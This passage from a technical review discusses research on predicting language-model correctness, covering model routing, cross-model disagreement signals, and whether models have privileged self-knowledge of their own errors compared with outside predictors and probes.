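Drawing a risk-coverage curve requires marked answers, but a user has to choose the cutoff before marking. If the predictor is calibrated, the user can choose it from the predicted probabilities. When the accepted answers have an average probability of 0.95, about 5% should be wrong. But if only 85% of them are right on a new subject, the risk is 15%, three times what the user intended. Good ranking alone doesn't prevent this, so the small marked sample matters as much for choosing a cutoff as for the ECE.

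### Choosing between models

A system can use a router to send a question to a different model instead of declining it. The router usually estimates each model's chance of success and subtracts a penalty for that model's cost. The router has to compare several models on one question, while AUROC for a single target measures how well a predictor ranks questions for one model, so a predictor can do well at either task and poorly at the other.

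Under the one-parameter formula, the model with the highest ability has the best chance on every question. A router that uses only abilities and difficulties can therefore never do better than the strongest model, but it can save money. Suppose a strong model has an ability of 2 and a cheap one an ability of 0. On a question with difficulty −3, their chances are 99% and 95%, so the strong model may not be worth its price. At difficulty 1, their chances are 73% and 27%, so the strong model is probably worth it. At difficulty 5, both will almost certainly fail, so using the cheap one saves money.

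Lugoloobi and colleagues achieved similar savings with five options: two smaller models and GPT-OSS-20B at its three levels of effort. They trained a separate probe for each option to predict whether it would succeed before it answered, and a router used these predictions to choose among the options. On the MATH benchmark, the router matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost. On the 30 harder competition problems of AIME 2025, it matched the best option's 93.3% at about a third lower cost. On easier school problems, it picked a small mathematics model that did as well as the most expensive option for about a seventh of the price.

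To beat the strongest model, a router has to find questions that the strongest model fails and another model gets right. Such questions are common. *LLM Router* (2026) collected marks for a pool of frontier models and found that on 61.5% of questions some models were right and others wrong. All of them failed on only 14.2%, so a perfect router, often called an oracle, would be right on nearly 86%.

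Existing routers capture little of this potential. *The Routing Plateau* compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below the oracle. The five best methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. One of them was k-nearest neighbours, which finds the most similar training questions and picks the model that did best on them. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) also found that routing methods performed similarly, across 33 models and 21 datasets, and that several recent routers, including widely used commercial ones, didn't reliably beat a simple baseline.

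In *The Routing Plateau*, questions that few models get right make up 14% of the paper's own benchmark but account for almost 65% of the gap between the routers and the oracle. The models that answer these questions correctly are often not the strongest ones, yet the routers kept choosing models that do well overall. The routers had mostly learned each model's general ability, much as the one-parameter formula would suggest.

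Part of an oracle's lead could be luck, since it gets credit whenever any model happens to guess correctly. To check this, the same researchers sampled ten answers from each model and graded the majority answer. About 93% of the lead remained, so most of it reflects repeatable differences between models. Combining ten times as much data, larger text encoders and full fine-tuning recovered little of this lead, improving eight routers by an average of 1.24 points.

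The paper suggests giving routers part of each model's answer. Xiao and colleagues' results fit this suggestion, since their predictor did much better with either the answer letter or the full response than with the question alone. But having several models each generate part of an answer would use up some of the savings from routing.

Routing is even harder on new kinds of task. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) left out one source dataset at a time and trained routers on the others. They scored the routers by accuracy minus a cost penalty, averaged over 13 penalty levels. On RouterBench, a standard collection, a nearest-neighbour router using ordinary embeddings scored 0.662, the same as always choosing the best single model.

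The embeddings caused the problem. When the training data included a question's own dataset, that dataset supplied about 95% of the question's nearest neighbours. When Torti and colleagues removed that dataset, most of the neighbours came from a single other dataset, because it resembled the missing one in topic or format. This other dataset was rarely the one that best predicted which models would do well.

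They then replaced the embeddings with Qwen2.5-7B's activations on the question, and the score rose to 0.701. They used Qwen2.5-7B in the same way for every candidate model, so the improvement came from a better description of the question, not from access to the models being compared. Because the scores combine accuracy and cost, some of the gain may come from lower costs rather than more correct answers.

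### Using disagreement instead of marked answers

All these methods need marked answers, which may be expensive or unavailable. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, instead use a second model, the verifier, which needs no training. They give it the question and the target model's answer, and record the probability it assigns to each token of that answer. If these probabilities are low, the answer is more likely to be wrong.

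Their main measure, cross-model perplexity, is

exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability that the verifier gives each token. For an answer of one token, this is simply 1/p. If the verifier gives the letter C a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives C a probability of 0.01, the perplexity is 100. A second measure, cross-model entropy, records how uncertain the verifier is at each position, whichever token the target chose. Both require the verifier to read the answer once but not to write anything.

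On MMLU, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.727 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.595 for the target model's uncertainty about its own answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figures were 0.623 and 0.584. On TriviaQA without supporting documents, the target's own uncertainty did better, with 0.779 against 0.750 for cross-model perplexity.

Much of the signal probably comes from the verifier's own ability to answer the question. Gorbett and Jana also had the verifier answer each question and checked whether its answer matched the other model's. On pairs where the verifier was clearly more accurate, this gave an AUROC of 0.756 on MMLU, close to the 0.749 for perplexity. On GSM8K it gave 0.898, far above the 0.623 for perplexity, but the verifier had to solve every problem.

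The method can also do worse than chance. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions with supporting documents, its perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42. Gorbett and Jana suggest that the two models had the same gaps. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen's entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 on the same answers, and Mistral's perplexity on its own answers scored even lower than Qwen's, at 0.30. Perplexity may have been penalising unusual wording instead of mistakes, a weakness the paper acknowledges.

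In routing, a cheap model answers first, and the system passes the question to the verifier if the two models disagree strongly. Gorbett and Jana measure how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this closes, averaged over every possible number of questions passed on. By their formula, passing on questions at random would score 0.5, although the paper gives the random score as 0. On MMLU, routing by cross-model perplexity scored 0.803, while routing by the cheap model's own uncertainty scored 0.546, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from random routing.

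The pooled predictor's AUROCs on MMLU are between 0.84 and 0.89, well above the 0.727 for disagreement. The comparison is loose, because the models differ and Gorbett and Jana's target models gave only a letter, not a full response. But training on marked answers should help, and Gorbett and Jana recommend supervised routers wherever labelled data can be collected. Disagreement is most useful for a new subject before anyone has marked the about 700 answers needed to recalibrate a pooled predictor.

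### How an answer history ages

Developers replace models often, so an answer history soon describes models that few people use. According to *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (2026), most routers still depend on the tasks and candidate models in their training data. It describes two systems meant to reduce this dependence. IRT-Router estimates each model's abilities and each question's characteristics to better handle unfamiliar cases. ICL-Router builds a description of a new model from examples of its performance, so the router doesn't have to be retrained.

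This flexibility may reduce accuracy. With a fixed set of models in *The Routing Plateau*, IRT-Router averaged 72.4% accuracy, compared with 77.0% for the nearest-neighbour method. But that test didn't include new models, which IRT-Router was designed to handle. By contrast, the probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues use must be trained separately for each new model on that model's marked answers, and users need access to its activations.

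How well an old history predicts a new model's correctness depends on how the new model differs from earlier ones. If it is stronger across the board, the order of questions from easiest to hardest will stay roughly the same. The old predictor will underrate the model, but recalibration can correct that. If the developers have changed how the model is trained, the order itself may change. Zhou and colleagues found that training models to reason at length improved their logic and mathematics in particular. A predictor whose history predates such models might still predict failure on long calculations. Recalibration can't correct this separately, because it gives all questions with the same original score the same new score.

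A few hundred newly marked answers can distinguish the two cases. If ECE has risen but AUROC has not fallen, as on TriviaQA, recalibration should be enough. If AUROC has fallen, the predictor needs new training data. With 700 answers, the typical sampling error of an AUROC near 0.89 is about 0.01, so a sample of that size would reveal a large drop but not a small one.

If a provider updates a model without renaming it, the change is harder to notice, and the predictor will keep applying the old record. Newer training data can also include the benchmark questions, which makes the model look more reliable on the benchmark than it is on new questions. The predictor, Qwen3-8B, has fixed knowledge, so as the models it checks improve, it will be able to recognise fewer and fewer of their mistakes. Adding new histories to the pool won't solve this unless developers also replace the predictor with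 a stronger model.

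## Does a model predict its own correctness better than another model can?

A predictor trained across many models can predict the correctness of models outside its training data, but a model might still predict its own correctness better. To test this, researchers give the target model and another model the same evidence and compare their predictions. When both are given the answer, the stronger model is usually more accurate, regardless of which one wrote the answer. When both are given only the question, models have been slightly better at predicting their own correctness, but the margins are about as large as the experimental noise.

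### How the comparison works

To compare two models, A and B, researchers train a copy of each on A's answer history and test both copies on A's answers to new questions. They then do the same with B's history. This gives four scores, two for models predicting their own correctness and two for models predicting each other's. The AUROCs below are invented.

| Target | Predicted by A | Predicted by B |
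|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Model B predicts correctness better than model A does, whether the answers are B's or A's. The margin is 0.05 in both cases, so B's advantage in predicting its own correctness isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

A fairer measure is the self-advantage, which is the average score for self-prediction minus the average score for predicting the other model. In the example, it is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. Subtracting cancels any fixed differences in how well the models predict and in how predictable they are. For a larger grid, the self-advantage is the average of the diagonal, where target and predictor are the same model, minus the average of all the other scores.

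### The first comparisons

Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with 12 billion parameters and the same architecture. Model A was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They fine-tuned each model to give P(IK) for its own TriviaQA results, then examined the questions that only one model got right, 650 for model A and 826 for model B.

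| Questions | Average P(IK) from model A | Average P(IK) from model B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is right | 46.3% | 40.9% |
| Only B is right | 40.8% | 47.7% |

Each model's P(IK) was about six percentage points higher on the questions that it alone got right. P(IK) therefore reflects more than difficulty shared by both models. But each model was trained only on its own history, and another model trained on that history might have learned the same pattern.

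Kadavath and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which they trained both models on both histories. For B's answers, B's AUROC was 0.872 and A's was 0.846. For A's answers, both models scored 0.863. The researchers called these results "mixed but encouraging". The average self-advantage is 0.013. Perhaps only B had self-knowledge, or perhaps both models had a little and B was also the better predictor, which would have hidden A's advantage.

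Later papers found other models more useful for predicting correctness. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) estimated the confidence of models such as GPT-4, which at the time didn't reveal the probabilities of their outputs. For each multiple-choice question, it scored GPT-4's answer with the probability that a weaker model, Llama 2 70B, gave to Llama's own answer. Over 12 datasets, this score separated GPT-4's correct answers from its incorrect ones slightly better than GPT-4's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.657 against 0.646. For GPT-3.5 the gap was much larger, at 0.708 against 0.514.

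Llama 2 didn't see GPT-4's answer, so its probability could help only by indicating which questions were hard. Shrivastava and colleagues found that a model made a better substitute when it tended to get the same questions right as the target. The correlation between the substitute's correctness and GPT-4's was 0.39 for Llama 2 70B and 0.19 for Llama 2 13B.

This comparison changes both the model and the way confidence is measured, so it isn't a fair test of self-knowledge. GPT-4 stated only eight different confidence values across the 12 datasets, and chose 0.9 for half the questions. Llama 2's probabilities took 1,456 different values. When Llama 2 predicted the correctness of its own answers, its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.548, while its probabilities reached 0.738. GPT-4's hidden probabilities might likewise have done much better than its stated confidence.

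Combining GPT-4's stated confidence with Llama 2's probability raised the AUROC to 0.699, so GPT-4's confidence added information that Llama 2's probability lacked. This information need not have been self-knowledge, because adding a different model's confidence can also help. Combining GPT-4's stated confidence with Claude-v1.3's improved on GPT-4's alone by about 0.03.

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned both predictors, which removes the difference in measurement. They trained models on about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 benchmarks, with the answer included in the input. Mistral 7B predicted the correctness of LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B did. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that what these predictors learn is probably not specific to one model, and contrasted this with the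 link Kadavath and colleagues had drawn between confidence and self-knowledge.

To find out what the predictors had learned, they also replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original marks. A predictor trained on this data could learn only which questions the target tends to get wrong. It did surprisingly well, but clearly worse than a predictor trained on the real answers, so the latter had also learned to judge whether an answer fits its question. Mistral 7B is generally the stronger model, so it may have beaten LLaMA-2 7B by judging this better. If so, its win is weak evidence about whether LLaMA-2 7B has self-knowledge.

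### Predicting from the question alone

Xiao and colleagues ran the comparison both with and without the answer. They fine-tuned models of up to 72 billion parameters on one another's MMLU histories, using the same settings as their single-model predictors. The table shows the AUROCs for each pair of models and those from Kadavath and colleagues' second experiment.

| Models A and B | Input | A predicts A | B predicts A | B predicts B | A predicts B | Self-advantage |
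|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 12B models (Kadavath and colleagues) | Question | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.872 | 0.846 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | Question | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.714 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Question | 0.730 | 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.703 | +0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Question | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.753 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | With answer | 0.791 | 0.790 | 0.775 | 0.804 | −0.014 |
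| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | With answer | 0.838 | 0.784 | 0.788 | 0.875 | −0.017 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no special information about their own correctness. Their main evidence comes from the two largest models, which made predictions from the question alone. Llama3-70B predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness with 78.2% accuracy.

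But these figures can't show whether a model predicts its own correctness better than another model can. Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have been at least as accurate as either model. The next table gives the accuracies for three large targets, first from the question alone and then with the answer.

| Target | Base rate | Predicted by Qwen2.5-72B | Predicted by Llama3-70B | Predicted by Gemma3-27B |
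|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.5% | 83.1% → 84.6% | 82.8% → 84.4% | 82.7% → 84.3% |
| Llama3-70B | 78.3% | 78.2% → 84.4% | 77.6% → 80.7% | 77.4% → 82.2% |
| Gemma3-27B | 78.8% | 78.4% → 84.9% | 78.4% → 81.7% | 79.1% → 82.5% |

Only one of the nine question-only accuracies is above the base rate. It comes from Gemma3-27B predicting its own correctness, and the 0.3-point difference could easily be chance. A strong target gets most kinds of question right, so a predictor given only the question should rarely put the chance of success below one half. Two predictors can therefore have almost the same accuracy even if one is much better at identifying the questions the target is more likely to get wrong.

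AUROC can detect such a difference, and its results are more mixed. In predicting the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers, the two predictors are nearly equal, with 0.747 for Llama3-70B itself and 0.753 for Qwen2.5-72B. For Qwen2.5-72B's answers, Qwen2.5-72B is clearly the better predictor, with 0.763 against 0.732 for Llama3-70B.

With about 3,500 test questions, each of these scores has a sampling error of about 0.009. The gap of 0.006 for Llama3-70B is well within that error, but the gap of 0.031 for Qwen2.5-72B is probably too large to come from the choice of test questions alone. It is also unlikely to come from LoRA training suiting one model better than the other. Xiao and colleagues single out this pair because the two models have the same number of layers and the same width, so LoRA should affect both in much the same way.

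Qwen2.5-72B leads Llama3-70B by 0.031 when predicting Qwen2.5-72B's correctness, but by only 0.006 when predicting Llama3-70B's. A fixed difference in skill would produce the same lead on both targets, so it can't fully explain these scores. The four scores fit a general lead of 0.0185 for Qwen2.5-72B plus a gain of 0.0125 for either model when it predicts itself. On this reading, Qwen2.5-72B's greater general skill accounts for more than half of its 0.031 lead, and Llama3-70B has the same self-advantage, but its weaker general skill hides it.

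A self-advantage of 0.0125 is about the size of the differences between repeated measurements. Xiao and colleagues report the AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B's question-only prediction of itself in two comparisons, as 0.719 and 0.730. Swapping these values would double the self-advantage in one comparison and more than halve it in the other. They also report two values for Llama3.1-8B's accuracy at predicting itself, 69.4% and 67.7%.

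Still, all four question-only comparisons in the table have a positive self-advantage. If there were no real effect and the comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance one time in 16. Qwen2.5-7B appears in two of the comparisons, so they aren't fully independent and the evidence is weaker than that. The results are compatible with no self-advantage or a small one of around 0.01, but they are hard to reconcile with a large one, at least for these models and this way of training them.

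A model's small advantage over one outside model in predicting its own correctness could also disappear against a better one. Llama3.1-8B predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.728, ahead of Qwen2.5-7B's 0.703. But Qwen3-8B, trained on the same history and also given only the question, reached 0.735, and the pooled version reached 0.781. The pooled predictor had more data than Llama3.1-8B did, but all of it was available to outside models.

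This doesn't quite prove that Llama3.1-8B had no information that the outsiders lacked, because a predictor can be worse overall and still have some unique information. A more direct test would add Llama3.1-8B's own prediction to the best outsider's, and compare the gain with that from adding a third model's prediction instead. If Llama3.1-8B had unique information about its own correctness, its prediction would help more. If the gain came only from having a second prediction, both would help equally. Researchers could also train Llama3.1-8B on the pooled histories, so that it had the same data as the pooled predictor.

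A small effect may also not show up in an average over all questions, because two good models get most of the same questions right. Researchers can look more closely by using probes or by testing only the questions on which the models disagree.

### Why a stronger model wins when it sees the answer

When predictors also see the target's answer, the self-advantage becomes negative. One reason is that a predictor can check the answer, which favours models that know more. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.788 for Llama3-70B predicting its own. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen2.5-72B's greater knowledge of the subjects in MMLU. Qwen2.5-72B was also the most accurate predictor for all three large targets.

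The Gemma3 family shows the effect of strength more clearly, because its models differ mainly in size. With the answers shown, the 4-billion-parameter model predicted its own correctness with 68.7% accuracy, while the 27-billion-parameter model predicted the 4-billion-parameter model's correctness with 83.1% accuracy. The 12-billion-parameter model predicted its own correctness with 79.6% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the 27-billion-parameter model did the predicting. The 4-billion-parameter model predicted the 27-billion-parameter model's correctness with 79.4% accuracy, barely above the base rate of 78.8%.

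Even a model no stronger than the target has an advantage in judging the target's answers, because the target is likely to repeat its own mistakes when it checks them. Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. The questions A misses are unrelated to those B misses, and each model picks a wrong option at random on the questions it misses. Each then judges A's answers by comparing them with its own.

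| Predictor | Accepts A's right answers | Accepts A's wrong answers | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0.50 |
| B | 80% | 7% | 83% | 0.87 |

Model A always agrees with its own answers, so its agreement doesn't separate the right ones from the wrong ones. Model B disagrees with nearly all of A's wrong answers, although B is no more accurate than A. B's advantage in predicting A's correctness is smaller with real models, because a model can assign low confidence to its own answer and because different models make many of the same mistakes.

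The same pattern appears with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B when the answers are shown. Qwen2.5-7B predicted the correctness of Llama3.1-8B's answers better than that of its own (AUROC 0.804 versus 0.791). Llama3.1-8B also did better on Qwen2.5-7B's answers than on its own (0.790 versus 0.775). These gaps are small, but neither model's general skill can explain them.

Fine-tuning might have hidden self-knowledge the models already had. To check this, Xiao and colleagues compared five models without fine-tuning them. Each row of the table shows the five models' AUROC scores for predicting one target.

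| Target | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | **0.633** | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.844 | 0.736 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.553 | **0.695** | 0.720 | 0.823 | 0.693 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.532 | 0.679 | **0.717** | 0.819 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.506 | 0.710 | 0.716 | **0.794** | 0.633 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.520 | 0.727 | 0.677 | 0.822 | **0.587** |

Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of every target, including itself. Its lead on its own answers doesn't show self-knowledge, because it also led on the other four models' answers, and its score for itself was the lowest of its five scores. Gemma3-4B's score for itself was also its lowest. All five models, including Mistral-7B, had their highest scores on Mistral-7B's answers, so its mistakes were evidently easy to spot.

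Over the whole grid, the self-advantage is −0.009. A weakness of the untrained comparison is that it also depends on how well each model handles a yes-or-no question about an answer. Mistral-7B's scores for the other four models are between 0.506 and 0.553, close to chance, although it could presumably answer many of the questions correctly itself. There is no sign of self-knowledge in the grid, but predictors that are given the answer are poorly suited to detecting it, since differences in model strength can easily outweigh a small self-advantage.

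### Predicting behaviour instead of correctness

Researchers have also tested whether models can predict facts about themselves other than correctness, such as what they will write. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known positive result. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) summarises it as showing that a model fine-tuned for the task predicted its own behaviour better than an equally informed outside model did. Singh and colleagues add that the model may do this by simulating its own response, which would give it information that outside models lack but wouldn't require it to monitor its internal states.

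Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise two concerns about that result. The models needed fine-tuning before they showed strong signs of introspection, and the comparison didn't control for how similar the two models were. Similarity matters because a model that behaves very differently from the target will tend to predict it badly, while a very similar model might do as well as the target itself. Song, Hu and Mahowald controlled for similarity in their own tests and found no introspection about grammar and other knowledge of language.

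*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without fine-tuning, models predicted their own behavior better on average than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). In one of the four tasks, a model predicts a particular word of its own response, such as the fifth. In another, it predicts which of two actions it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning, so they couldn't produce the response first.

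This test makes a self-advantage easier to find than a test of correctness does. Naphade and colleagues chose open-ended tasks because different models respond to them differently, so an outsider can't predict the target's response well from what it would do itself. An outsider can predict correctness this way, because models find many of the same questions hard. The outsiders in this test also had no training on the target's past responses, whereas those of Xiao and colleagues learned from about 10,000 marked answers.

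*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) found that models were no better at judging their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, than at judging each other's. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence and then said whether their temperature was high or low. They did no better than chance overall, and nearly always said "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one.

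Temperature is unusually hard for a model to detect because the software applies it after the model has computed its probabilities. The model could infer the setting only from how improbable the chosen words were. A model that can't detect its temperature may still have information about what it knows.

Song and colleagues also propose a stricter standard that does apply to correctness. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Llama3-70B's predictions of its own correctness fail this standard when the answer is shown. Its AUROC was 0.788, while Qwen3-8B, a model about a ninth of its size, reached 0.803 after training on the same history.

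Some apparent self-reports need no inside information. Singh and colleagues re-examined a study in which the prompt contradicts a fact the model knows, for example by suggesting that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict, from 30 labelled examples, how strongly its activations favoured each version of the fact. A simple classifier that received only representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did as well or better. For Llama 3-70B, the classifier's accuracy was 50% and 55% on the two versions of the task, compared with 46% and 54% for the model. The classifier had more examples to learn from, but its success shows that much of the answer could be predicted from the input alone. Similarly, an assessor that predicts correctness from the question shows that much of what P(IK) estimates can be predicted without inside information.

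Training can improve a model's predictions of its own behaviour, but the improvement doesn't show where the information comes from. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, trained models to predict whether a change to the prompt would change their behaviour. In one case, renaming two variables in a piece of code reduced the number of responses in which Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the code from 26 of 30 to 1 of 30. The trained models also improved on kinds of prompt that were not in their training data. Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that the improvement involves privileged access, and another model trained on the same experiments might have learned to predict the same effects.

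Even if a model clearly predicts its own behaviour better than another model can, it won't necessarily predict its own correctness better, because correctness also depends on the world. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia could predict that answer perfectly and still assign a high probability to its being correct. A model may also be unable to predict which option it will pick on an obscure four-option question, but still predict that it will be guessing and so estimate its chance of success at about one in four.

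Predicting its own behaviour would help a model judge its correctness most if it could predict how much its answers would vary. If it would give the same answer in 30 attempts, that answer is more likely to be right than if it would give a dozen different ones. A model that could predict this variation better than other models can should also be better at predicting its own correctness from the question alone, but in the pairs tested, the self-advantage with only the question was at most 0.013.

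## Does agreement between models hide what internal states reveal?

The comparisons between fine-tuned models averaged over all questions, which may have hidden an advantage for models predicting their own correctness. Ashuach and colleagues looked for this advantage by comparing probes on a model's own activations with probes on another model's, first on all questions and then only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. On the second set, the model's own activations predicted its correctness slightly better for factual questions, but not for mathematics. This result is hard to interpret because selecting questions in this way puts probes on the other model at a disadvantage.

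### Probing a model's own activations and those of others

The three main targets were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B. Each answered questions from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). Ashuach and colleagues left out the documents that HotpotQA normally supplies with its questions, so the models had to answer from memory. Factual answers could have up to 32 tokens and counted as correct if they contained an accepted form of the reference answer. Mathematical solutions could have up to 2,048 tokens, and each dataset's official script checked the result.

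For each target model, the researchers trained probes on activations from the target, the other two models, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which produces embeddings and doesn't answer questions. All four models received the same questions, and the researchers trained every probe to predict whether the target answered correctly. A self-probe uses the target's own activations, while an outside probe uses another model's.

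The main measure is the self-probe's AUROC minus the best outside probe's AUROC, usually averaged over the sampled layers. Unlike the self-advantage calculated for the fine-tuned models, this gap doesn't cancel out differences in general skill.

On the full factual test sets, Gemma's self-probe beat the best outside probe by 0.017 to 0.021. But Gemma's activations were usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' correctness, so they were probably more informative about questions in general. For Llama and Qwen, the gaps ranged from −0.012 to +0.002. In mathematics, no model had an advantage. Replacing logistic regression with a small neural network did not change the conclusions.

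### How agreement can hide a difference

Ashuach and colleagues point out that agreement between models could explain why the full test sets seem to show that a model's activations contain nothing special about its own correctness. A probe that reads another model's activations may detect whether that model will answer correctly and use that to predict whether the target will. This works well without access to the target if the two models usually succeed and fail together.

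Suppose two models, the target and a peer, each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and have the same result on 80 of them.

| | Peer right | Peer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target right | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Target wrong | 10 | 20 | 30 |

A predictor that uses only the peer's correctness scores the target's answer 1 if the peer was right and 0 if the peer was wrong. Its AUROC is the probability that it scores a random question the target got right above a random question the target got wrong, counting ties as half. The first question scores higher if the peer got it right and the second wrong, which has a probability of 60/70 × 20/30, or 57%. The scores tie if the peer had the same result on both, which has a probability of 38%. The AUROC is therefore 0.57 + 0.38/2 = 0.76.

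Judging by the gaps and percentages in the paper, the probes had AUROCs of roughly 0.75 to 0.8 on the full factual sets. Perfect knowledge of a peer's results could therefore predict the target's correctness about as well as a probe on the target's own activations. A real outside probe has imperfect information about the peer's results, but it can also use the question's subject and apparent difficulty.

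On the 20 questions where the models disagree, the same predictor has an AUROC of 0. The peer is wrong whenever the target is right, so the predictor ranks every wrong answer above every right one.

Even unrelated models would agree on some questions by chance. If two such models were each right 70% of the time, they would both be right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%, so they would agree on 58%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) discusses error consistency, a measure that corrects for this. If two models with the same accuracy agreed on 80% of questions, they would exceed chance agreement by 22 points out of a possible 42, which gives a score of 0.52. Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike* considers this a flaw for its own purposes, but it suits correctness prediction, where all that matters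 is whether each answer is right or wrong.

Ashuach and colleagues found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined two collections of results, covering 349 and 71 models, and found that models also often chose the same wrong answer. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the paper identifies no publicly stated connection between the two models.

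More accurate models also made more similar errors. High accuracy raises agreement even between unrelated models, since two that are each right 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of questions. As models improve, researchers will therefore have fewer disagreements to study, and a peer's success will predict the target's even better.

### Testing only the disagreements

Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes on disagreement subsets, the questions on which exactly one of two models is right, so that a probe could not rely on the peer's success to predict the target's. They still trained the probes on all kinds of questions. An outside probe trained on disagreements alone could have learned to use signs that the peer was right to predict that the target was wrong.

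The table shows the self-probe's lead over the best outside probe on factual questions. This version of the experiment also included the larger Qwen3-32B as an outside source, which made the comparison harder for the self-probes.

| Target and dataset | All questions, layer average | Disagreements, layer average | Disagreements, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, Mintaka | +0.017 | +0.023 | +0.056 |
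| Gemma2-9B, TriviaQA | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.081 |
| Gemma2-9B, HotpotQA | +0.021 | +0.025 | +0.035 |
| Llama3.1-8B, Mintaka | +0.002 | +0.032 | +0.065 |
| Llama3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.000 | +0.018 | +0.030 |
| Llama3.1-8B, HotpotQA | −0.012 | +0.020 | +0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Mintaka | −0.005 | +0.016 | +0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | −0.010 | +0.015 | +0.039 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | −0.007 | +0.015 | +0.031 |

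All nine leads on the disagreement subsets were positive, and seven of the nine layer averages were statistically significant. All nine were significant when Qwen3-32B was excluded as a source. When Qwen3-32B was the target, its self-probe led by 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA but had no lead on Mintaka.

Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%. This appears to mean that the self-probe closes about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score, not that its AUROC is 0.05 higher.

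On MATH, the self-probes of the three main targets trailed outside probes by 0.004 to 0.011 when averaged over layers. At the best layer, the differences ranged from −0.007 to +0.011. On GSM1K, outside probes led by 0.090 to 0.145 at the best layer.

The factual advantage also depends on layer depth. The gap was close to zero or slightly negative in early layers, then became reliably positive starting at about layer 10 to 15, roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through the probed layers, and generally grew in later layers. On MATH the gap stayed near zero at all depths, and on GSM1K it was mostly negative. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that factual success depends on whether a particular model retrieves a fact from memory, a process that builds up over the layers, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on its structure, which is available to any model.

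Timing may also help explain the mathematical result. The probes read the activations at the end of the question. A factual answer follows within 32 tokens, so the model may already be retrieving it. A mathematical solution can continue for hundreds of tokens, and the step that decides whether it succeeds may come long after that point. The target model could have private information about its progress later in the solution, which these probes would miss.

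### What the gap proves

A disagreement subset has one real strength as a test of self-knowledge. Under the one-parameter ability-and-difficulty formula, it removes difficulty completely. For a model with a given ability, the odds of success on a question are e^(ability − difficulty). Assuming that the two models succeed or fail independently once difficulty is fixed, the odds that the target is the one that was right are

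e^(target's ability − difficulty) / e^(peer's ability − difficulty) = e^(target's ability − peer's ability)

If the target's ability is 1 and the peer's is 0, the target is correct in 73% of their disagreements, whether the questions are easy or hard, because difficulty cancels out. A probe that had learned only difficulty would therefore have an AUROC of 0.5 on the questions where the two models disagree. To do better, it would have to have learned something about the strengths of these particular models.

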